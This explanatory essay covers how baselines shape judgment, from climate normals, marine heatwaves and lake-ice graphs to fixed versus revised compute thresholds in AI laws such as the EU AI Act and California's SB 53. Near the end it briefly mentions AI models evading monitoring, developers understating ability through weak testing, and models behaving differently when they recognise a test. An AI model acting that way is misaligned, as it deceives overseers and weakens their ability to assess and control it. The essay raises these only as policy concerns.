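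Scientists disagree about whether updating climate normals every ten years misleads people. In the Los Angeles Times' *America's new normal* (2021), the climate scientist Michael Mann says that the practice "'normalizes' away climate change", and prefers a constant baseline such as 1951–1980. Natalie Mahowald and Jason Furtado reply that updates help cities prepare for floods, farmers decide what to plant and doctors respond to health problems. The normal US temperature rose by about half a degree Fahrenheit at each of the last two updates, and has risen by 1.7 degrees since the first normals, for 1901–1930. Farmers need the latest figure to choose seeds, but voters need the total rise to judge how far the climate has changed. Mann's objection applies best to daily weather reports, which reach many voters and usually compare the day with the latest normals.

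Even so, the latest normals shift more slowly than most people's sense of what is normal. If people judge by the past two to eight years, as Moore and colleagues estimated from Twitter posts, a typical year in the example would seem at most 0.10 °C warmer than normal. The 30-year normals would show a difference three to five times as large. A rolling reference that moves slowly enough can therefore reveal change that an institution's staff would miss.

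### The dispute over marine heatwaves

Oceanographers have argued over the same choice because it determines what counts as a marine heatwave, a period of unusually warm water. They commonly set the threshold at the 90th percentile, the temperature exceeded on only 10% of days in the reference period for that place and season. Smith, Sen Gupta and colleagues checked 100 prominent studies for *Baseline matters* (2025) and found that 96 used only a fixed reference period.

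As the water warms, more days exceed a fixed threshold. Suppose temperatures for a given time of year follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and 10% of days are above the threshold at first. That share rises to 39% after 1 °C of warming, 76% after 2 °C and 96% after 3 °C. The problem is smaller on land, where temperatures vary more. With a standard deviation of 4 °C, 2 °C of warming raises the share only to 22%.

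Amaya, Jacox and colleagues (2023), in *Marine heatwaves need clear definitions so coastal communities can adapt*, object that a fixed baseline eventually leads to a "perpetual heatwave". They would reserve "marine heatwave" for water that is extremely warm relative to a recent, moving baseline, and use "total heat exposure" for heatwaves and long-term warming combined. Their main reason is that a fishing fleet might stop fishing for a few weeks during a brief hot spell, but lasting warming may require new fishing grounds, permits and equipment. According to a US report, the Gulf of Maine was in a marine heatwave for more than 80% of 2021. A manager who read only that figure could not tell whether the gulf was having more hot spells or had become warmer overall.

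Alex Sen Gupta and colleagues replied in *Marine heatwaves definition duel heats up* (2023) that a fixed baseline matches the growing damage to marine life. They argued that a moving baseline could falsely suggest that extremes and their effects will hardly change. The arithmetic supports this. If the threshold comes from the previous 30 years and the water warms by 0.02 °C a year, about 16% of days exceed it every year, however long the warming continues. In Smith and colleagues' simulated data, the share rose only from about 15% to 20% between 1931 and 2100, and part of that rise occurred because the warming accelerated.

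*Baseline matters* has authors from both sides, including Amaya and Sen Gupta. They still disagree about the name, but agree that the right baseline depends on what is at risk. A slow-growing species that cannot adapt faces all the warming since the reference period, so a fixed baseline better reflects its danger. A species with a short life cycle may adapt to gradual warming and suffer only from sudden heat, which a moving baseline isolates. Because nobody knows how fast most species can adapt, Smith and colleagues suggest giving decision-makers results from several baselines. They favor a fixed baseline for comparisons over decades.

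Each side also predicts how the public will react. Amaya and colleagues think "extreme" will lose its meaning if the water is always extremely warm, and that people may become desensitized. Smith and colleagues note that a moving baseline could lead people to accept a damaged ocean as normal, while a fixed one could cause climate anxiety, which may lead to more action or less. The hospital studies give some support to the concern about desensitization, since nurses responded more slowly after many alarms that needed no action. But a permanent marine heatwave may well need action, even though the label no longer distinguishes a bad year from a worse one.

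Adding higher categories to a scale can distinguish worse conditions from the old maximum without moving the baseline. NOAA's Coral Reef Watch recently added three alert levels for heat stress beyond the range of its old scale. People used to the old maximum could then see that conditions had worsened. If the warming continues, readings may reach the top of the new scale too, but old and new readings will remain comparable.

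### Lake ice and temperature graphs

How scientists display long records may also affect how people respond to them. Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, used to freeze hard enough for skating almost every winter. Grace Liu, then a student there, interviewed residents who had noticed the loss of ice but did not necessarily connect it to climate change. Liu worked with Jake Snell, Thomas Griffiths and Rachit Dubey on *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), which tested whether a yes-or-no record makes gradual warming more noticeable.

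In *Informing the Boiling Frog*, researchers told participants about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on its lake. One group saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the two records with matching correlations so that neither graph contained a stronger trend. Participants then rated the impact of climate change on the town from 1 to 10.

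| Experiment | Lake-freeze graph | Temperature graph |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional town: average rating of impact | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Five real lakes: average rating of impact | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Fictional town: share who saw a sudden shift | 73% | 56% |

These figures come from SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, which lists 766, 235 and 392 participants for the three experiments. Liu and colleagues' summary gives 799 for the main experiments and 398 for the follow-up. They report an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the lake graph would give a higher rating than one who saw the temperature graph about 61% of the time. Grist reports that the effect persisted even when the temperature graph included a trend line.

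Liu and colleagues attribute the effect to an "illusion" of sudden change. Suppose the chance that a lake freezes falls steadily from 90% to 10% over 80 winters. It freezes in about 70% of the first 40 winters and 30% of the last 40. Each winter is shown only as frozen or not, so a viewer can easily divide the record into a frozen era and an ice-free one, even though the chance fell by only one point a year. A temperature graph shows intermediate values, which make the gradual change easier to see.

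Their computational modeling and the third experiment support this account. People who saw the lake graph were more likely to report a changepoint, a moment when the pattern visibly shifts, and they agreed more on when it happened. In both groups, people who saw a changepoint rated the impact higher.

But the illusion may explain only part of the effect. The share who saw a changepoint differed by 17 percentage points, while ratings in the first experiment differed by 0.9 points. For the illusion to account for the whole difference in ratings, seeing a changepoint would have to raise a person's rating by more than five points on a ten-point scale. A yes-or-no question is a crude measure of how sudden a change looks, so the illusion may matter more than this suggests. The researchers also mention emotional connection and reduced mental effort as possible causes. People may care more about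 skating than about degrees, but that would not explain why people who saw the lake graph also thought the *temperature* had risen more.

The experiments compare two ways of graphing a record, not two baselines. Both groups could see all 80 years, so neither had to rely on recent memory. To test the effect of the baseline, researchers would have to show everyone the same temperatures, as differences from the 1961–1990 average for one group and from the latest normals for the other.

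### A popular graph that did not raise concern

The "warming stripes", another well-known display, had no such effect. The British climate scientist Ed Hawkins published them in 2018 as a row of colored bars, from blue for cool years to red for warm ones. Each bar's color shows how that year's temperature compares with a fixed average, for 1961–2010 in recent versions. Dubey believes the lake experiments explain why the stripes are popular.

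Dawson, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Know Your Stripes?*, tested warming stripes on 315 British adults. Some saw blue and red stripes, some saw purple and yellow ones, and some saw no graph. The three groups did not differ significantly in how risky they thought climate change was or in the share of a government budget they would spend on the environment (about 28% in each group). People who saw stripes were slightly less willing to change their behavior or vote for climate policies than people who saw no graph (an average of 5.7 out of 10 compared with 6.2), though the evidence for this difference is weak.

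The results don't contradict Liu's. The stripes use many shades, so they are not strictly binary, and Dawson and colleagues compared seeing them with seeing no graph, rather than with seeing a temperature graph. Their budget question also comes closer than an impact rating to measuring what people would do about a risk. A display might make change more visible without affecting how much of it people accept.

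Labels did help people read the stripes. In a second study with 315 other adults, 53% gave a roughly correct figure for warming since 1850 when the graph showed dates and temperatures, and 26% did when it had no labels. Perceived risk was again much the same in every group. People apparently need to see the numbers as well as the colors for a fixed reference to inform them.

### Whether an illusion may correct a blindness

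Liu and colleagues present the lake graph as a remedy for people's failure to notice slow change. But if it works by making a gradual change look sudden, it replaces one error with another. "We are not hoodwinking people," Dubey told Grist, because both graphs show the same trend. The lake graph also meets the standard that Lewandowsky and Whitmarsh (2018) set out in *Climate communication for biologists*. They consider a climate image legitimate if it captures a long-term trend, as photographs of a retreating glacier do, but not if it shows an isolated event, such as a snowball or a dead crop.

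The lake graph also shows a real loss. Water freezes at a particular temperature, so a small amount of warming can mean a winter without skating. A smooth temperature line doesn't show that consequence. Marlon, who studies climate communication at Yale, agrees that graphs like the lake one can convey urgency, but told Grist that they tend to lose complexity and richness.

No measurement can establish whether the impact on Liu's fictional town deserves a rating of 7.5 or 6.6, so the higher rating could be a correction or an exaggeration. Where a right answer exists, people don't always underestimate the change, though the idea of blindness suggests they would. Dawson's first group of participants estimated, on average, that the world had warmed by 6.8 °C since 1850, when the true figure was a little over 1 °C. People who saw stripes for the first time guessed even higher than people who had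 never seen them. These participants may still have underestimated the harm that one degree of warming does.

Correcting high estimates of past warming might also make people less willing to act, because in Dawson's second study those who gave higher estimates were more willing. Dawson and colleagues suggest giving people the right figure with a clear account of what that much warming does. This approach would still work after someone checked the numbers, whereas a campaign that relied on an exaggerated impression might not, and could leave people less inclined to believe the next warning.

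A false impression of a sudden shift can also lead to bad decisions. Someone who believes that a lake stopped freezing in 1985 may look for a cause in that year, or assume that winters have been stable since. A town that assumes this might replace its skating festival with a boating festival and not prepare for further warming. A graph maker can choose a threshold that makes a trend look like a sudden shift, or one that hides it. In a colder town that warmed by the same amount, the lake might still freeze every winter, so the yes-or-no graph would show no change.

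A reasonable rule is to choose a threshold because crossing it matters to people, and to show the underlying trend beside it. The 1.5 °C goal already works this way. October 2026 was the third month in a row above that level, which makes a simple headline, but the goal refers to warming averaged over decades, so readers also need the trend to see that a few months above 1.5 °C do not mean the world has missed the goal.

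### What a test over several years would need

Participants in the lake and stripe experiments answered questions in a single sitting, so the results can't show whether a fixed reference keeps people's judgment steady for years. People may get used to a striking graph, as they do to security warnings, and those who see 1.4 °C every year may start comparing each new figure with the last one instead of with 1850–1900. In the Chatbot Arena study, researchers could use fixed reference models to correct the ratings, but the models didn't stop voters from becoming harsher.

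Researchers could use the next update of the normals for a test. They could recruit a few thousand people by 2028 and send each a yearly weather report until 2034. Half would see the anomaly relative to the latest normals, and half would see it relative to 1961–1990. Each year, both groups would say how unusual the weather was, how worried they were, and how much they would pay to prevent further warming.

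If people judge by the reference they are given, only the first group should find the weather less unusual after the normals change in 2031. If the second group's sense of how unusual the weather is also stops rising as the figures grow, their own baseline has moved despite the fixed reference. If that group sees the weather as increasingly unusual but offers no more to prevent further warming, the fixed reference has made the change visible without making people less willing to accept it.

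## Whether AI laws should fix their thresholds or revise them

When lawmakers update a legal threshold, they change which companies have to follow the law, whereas an updated climate normal changes how people describe the weather. Several AI laws contain a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10^15 FLOP per second would take about 12 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and about four months to reach 10^26.

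Lawmakers use computation because it is easy to count. Models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) says that the EU's law regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Computation therefore serves as a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure. Similarly, a city might require sprinklers in every building above a certain floor area, a rule that works only while floor area remains a good guide to how badly a building could burn.

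### The main thresholds and who can change them

The table shows four thresholds as lawmakers adopted them.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The European Commission |
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | Tell the government about training and safety tests | The Secretary of Commerce |
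| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model; the largest companies also publish a safety framework | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | The legislature |

President Trump revoked the US order in January 2025, but its threshold remains in California's law, which took effect in January 2026, and in New York's, which is due to take effect in January 2027. Anchoring may partly explain why the states copied the figure, but they also had a practical reason, since companies can follow one shared number more easily than several.

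In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show that it is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

The Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, and mentions both better algorithms and more efficient hardware. These can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms achieve the same capabilities with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheap and common, which is a reason to raise it if the law should cover only the most advanced models. The Act's definition supports that narrower coverage, because it compares a model's capabilities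 with those of the most advanced models. The fixed number therefore stands for a baseline that moves as those models improve.

### More models above the line

A fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, has identified 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it could not rule out. Its newest entries date from about mid-2025, so the current total is probably higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

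The American figure may soon have the same problem. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first known model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its projection for 2030 was 61 in a more cautious scenario and 528 in the most aggressive one.

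Outsiders often have to guess whether a model exceeds a threshold, because many developers keep the amount of computation used in training secret. For some models, Epoch AI estimates this amount from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose true figures it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 operations could therefore easily be below the EU's threshold.

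### More ability below it

Developers also keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of ability. They then assumed that

C = k · ln(F) + b

Here C is a model's ability, F is its training computation, k is how much ability rises with computation, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same ability with less computation, by a factor of

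exp(Δb/k)

The central estimates were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which means the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 a year, or 36 over two years. If a model took 10^26 FLOP to train, an equally capable one would take about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP two years later, which is below both the EU and American thresholds.

On the same scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With computation fixed, better methods add about 0.3 points a year, so a developer using no more computation than GPT-4 did would match GPT-5 after about three and a half years. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, only about twice the EU's threshold.

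The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues could estimate k from only three families of Meta's Llama models, which gave yearly gains of 4, 5 and 20 times. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. If k were 1, methods would not be improving, and a fixed threshold would keep marking the same level of ability. If k were 50, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take only 4 × 10^22 two years later. The calculation also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, which the researchers could not test in detail.

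Anthropic has since provided more direct evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of the models below that level set new performance records. A company can therefore advance the frontier with models that California's threshold doesn't cover, although it may still have duties because of a larger model.

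Kaplan wrote "most", so the largest Claude models may still exceed the figure. But the total for the other models includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post calls this bad news for proposed international agreements to monitor large computing clusters, because dangerous models might not need such clusters.

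Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

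### Raising the figure or lowering it

Whether lawmakers need to raise or lower a threshold over time depends on which models they want it to cover. If they want to cover only models near the frontier, they have to raise it as the largest training runs grow. Epoch AI assumed in its projection that these runs would grow by a factor of 4.6 a year. Lawmakers who want to cover every model above a certain ability have to lower the threshold as methods improve.

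The table tracks a threshold of 10^25 for three years from 2023, using the central estimate of sixfold efficiency gains. The last column shows how much computation it would have taken with 2023 methods to match the ability of a model just below the threshold.

| Rule | Threshold in 2026 | Equivalent with 2023 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the figure alone | 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| Raise it with the largest training runs | 9.7 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^29 |
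| Lower it to hold ability constant | 4.6 × 10^22 | 10^25 |

The exact values mean little because small errors in the yearly rates multiply. But as long as methods keep improving, models the law doesn't cover will become more capable every year even if lawmakers leave the threshold alone, and this will happen faster if they raise it.

Holding ability constant also has a drawback, because the threshold would cover many models that probably pose little danger and whose developers may be small companies or universities. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that at least 324 models had already passed 10^23 FLOP, so a threshold of 4.6 × 10^22 would cover even more.

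### The dispute over the EU's figure

In January 2025, the French government asked the European Commission to update the EU's threshold and other criteria for systemic risk by August 2 of that year, before the rules applied, according to Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*.

By July, Germany was also pushing for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the two governments wanted to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a way to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

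Epoch AI's list puts two models from the French company Mistral at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would exempt both. A threshold of 10^26 would cover only two of the 25 models with numerical estimates, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude is speculative.

In April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, even though tens of models were expected to cross it within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). In July, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed its duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. The duties for general-purpose models, including the systemic-risk duties, stayed on schedule, as the National Law Review explains.

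The dispute appears to be unresolved as of December 2026. The Commission is collecting evidence that could inform a decision, and that evidence could support either a higher or a lower threshold. On November 16, its AI Office presented an advisory forum with a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### What revision would improve

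Accuracy is one reason to revise a threshold. A threshold chosen in 2023 reflects what models trained with 10^25 FLOP could do then, and people have since learned a good deal about those models. If several years of use have shown that models like GPT-4 are less dangerous than lawmakers feared, the law could reasonably leave similar models alone. That change would reflect sound learning, at least about harms common enough to have shown up by now.

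Another problem with a fixed threshold is workload. If the forecast for 2028 is right and the AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit doesn't grow, there will be roughly three to nine models for each member of staff. The staff could spend so much time on ordinary models that they examine the most dangerous ones too briefly. Companies would also spend money assessing risks that are probably small, and large companies can absorb this cost more easily than small ones.

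Raising a threshold to make it more accurate requires evidence that the risk is lower, while reducing workload is a reason to accept more risk. The French and German governments reportedly relied on the burden to companies. If the Commission raised the threshold on that basis, it should say that it was accepting more risk to reduce the burden, rather than call the change a technical correction.

### What revision could make worse

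Every revision gives companies a chance to lobby. A company just above the line knows how much it would save if the threshold rose, while the people who might be harmed are spread across the population and mostly unaware of the decision. Companies can also lobby for stricter rules, as Anthropic did when it proposed a lower threshold of 10^25. Anthropic says this threshold would cover more of its own models, which makes the proposal look less self-serving, but a company that already runs a large safety program may find new duties easier to meet than its rivals do.

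Revising a threshold can also hide how far it has moved if regulators compare each proposal only with last year's figure. A threshold raised by 50% every year would be more than 11 times the original after six years.

Frequent changes make planning harder as well. A developer might begin a training run below the threshold and find that the law covers the model by the time training ends. Bertuzzi describes the EU's decision as an early test of how to combine adaptability with legal predictability.

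A fixed threshold does not reliably protect against drift. If methods improve sixfold a year, leaving a threshold unchanged for three years exempts as much additional ability as raising it 216-fold would have if methods had not improved. Leaving it unchanged requires no vote or announcement, so it may attract less attention. A legislature that wants to keep the same level of protection may have to revise the threshold.

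### Thresholds based on what a model can do

A law could set a capability threshold, which would avoid having to infer a model's abilities from the computation used to train it. For example, it could apply extra duties to any model that enables people without scientific training to complete most steps in making a dangerous pathogen. The threshold would not need to change when developers found a way to train such a model with less computation.

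Capability thresholds are harder to apply in advance than compute thresholds. A developer can count FLOP before training but can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so duties that should apply during training might come too late. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. Regulators who replace an outdated test have to check that passing the new one requires the same ability, or they may move the threshold unintentionally.

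A single general score would not solve this. Ho and colleagues' scale predicted most test results well, but some Claude models did better at coding and worse at a test involving images than their overall scores implied. A model could therefore have an average score and still be unusually good at hacking.

A recent exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic shows how much the choice of measure matters. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. According to Kaplan, each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior.

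This proposal is voluntary, but a law could use the same principle and raise the limit only when safeguards improve. Competitors' progress alone would not justify raising it. Regulators would have to define the milestone before companies reached the limit, because a company waiting to proceed has a strong incentive to argue for an easier milestone.

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to relying on loss alone. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The later stages of training had added ability that loss does not measure. The comparison is imperfect because the two companies calculate loss on different data and the index scores come from tests with different settings.

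A limit on loss could also push developers to do more of that later training, which Kaplan warns may create its own safety problems. Anthropic would instead combine three measures: what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes. A combination is harder to manipulate than one number, but a regulator would still have to decide how to act when the measures conflict.

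### Decisions by officials

Officials can also judge models case by case, which the EU already allows alongside its compute threshold. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market since August 2026. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model that falls below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

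These arrangements are too new to show whether officials will often use their power to designate smaller models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first formal requests to August 24. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel held only its second regular meeting on November 23.

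Anthropic has asked for the US government to have the power to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes a later proposal that would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

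This standard refers directly to harm, so better training methods can't make it obsolete. But a risk has a probability as well as a size. Suppose officials in 2027 block any model with at least a 1% yearly chance of causing that much harm, and officials in 2030 block only those with at least a 5% chance. The accepted risk has risen fivefold, though the law's wording hasn't changed. To prevent this, the law would have to state a probability, and officials would need a credible way to estimate it, which is very difficult for rare disasters.

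Officials' judgment is most useful for models that a formula misses, such as a small model trained specifically for hacking. It protects less against habituation, because officials, like managers, may grow used to incidents or come under pressure from companies. If officials published their reasons for each decision, others could at least compare a decision in 2030 with a similar one in 2027.

### Scheduled reviews and the original figure

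California requires a state agency to advise each year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether to update the law's definitions. A fixed schedule prevents a company from choosing when the definitions are reviewed, for example just before it releases a model that would exceed a threshold. It also requires the state to check whether the thresholds still work. But a yearly review makes it easy to compare a threshold only with last year's figure.

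Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring every revision to report the total change since the original figure, much as climate agencies keep the 1961–1990 baseline alongside the latest normals. Suppose the Commission raised its threshold to 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It could accurately call this a threefold increase, but in a full report it would add that, on the central estimate, a model just below the new threshold would be as capable as one trained with about 6.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2023, roughly 650 times the original threshold. It would also give the range of uncertainty and the reason for accepting the change.

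| Design | What it holds steady | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Unrevised compute threshold | The number | Ability below the line and the count of models above it |
| Threshold tied to the largest training run | Coverage of models near the frontier | Ability below the line |
| Capability threshold | The ability that triggers duties, if tests remain comparable | The number of models with that ability and the harm they can do |
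| Size of harm, judged by officials | The size of harm | The probability that officials accept |
| Scheduled review | The date of each decision | The threshold |
| Report against the original figure | The standard of comparison | The threshold, but with the total change in view |

Tying the threshold to the largest training run would limit the workload the most. In Epoch AI's middle projection, about 11 notable models released in 2030 would use more than a tenth as much computation as the largest run. But if the leading companies became more dangerous together, the same share of models would face duties while the risk from the rest kept growing.

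A capability threshold comes closest to fixing the level of risk, but the risk can still change while the capability stays the same. A model that can find software flaws is more dangerous if thousands of people can use it without supervision than if only a few researchers can. It is less dangerous if companies fix their software first. Lawmakers may therefore have good reasons to raise or lower a capability threshold.

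A law could also use a compute threshold and capability tests in sequence. Developers would have to run a short set of tests on any model above a fairly low compute threshold, and only those whose models showed dangerous abilities would face the expensive duties. This would catch efficient models that a 10^26 threshold misses, while sparing most developers the full burden. Regulators could then lower the compute threshold as methods improved without greatly raising costs for developers of harmless models.

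This design would still depend on honest and competent testing. A developer could understate a model's ability by testing it badly, and a model might behave differently if it recognized the test. Regulators could rerun a sample of the tests and include old models as fixed references, as in the Chatbot Arena study.
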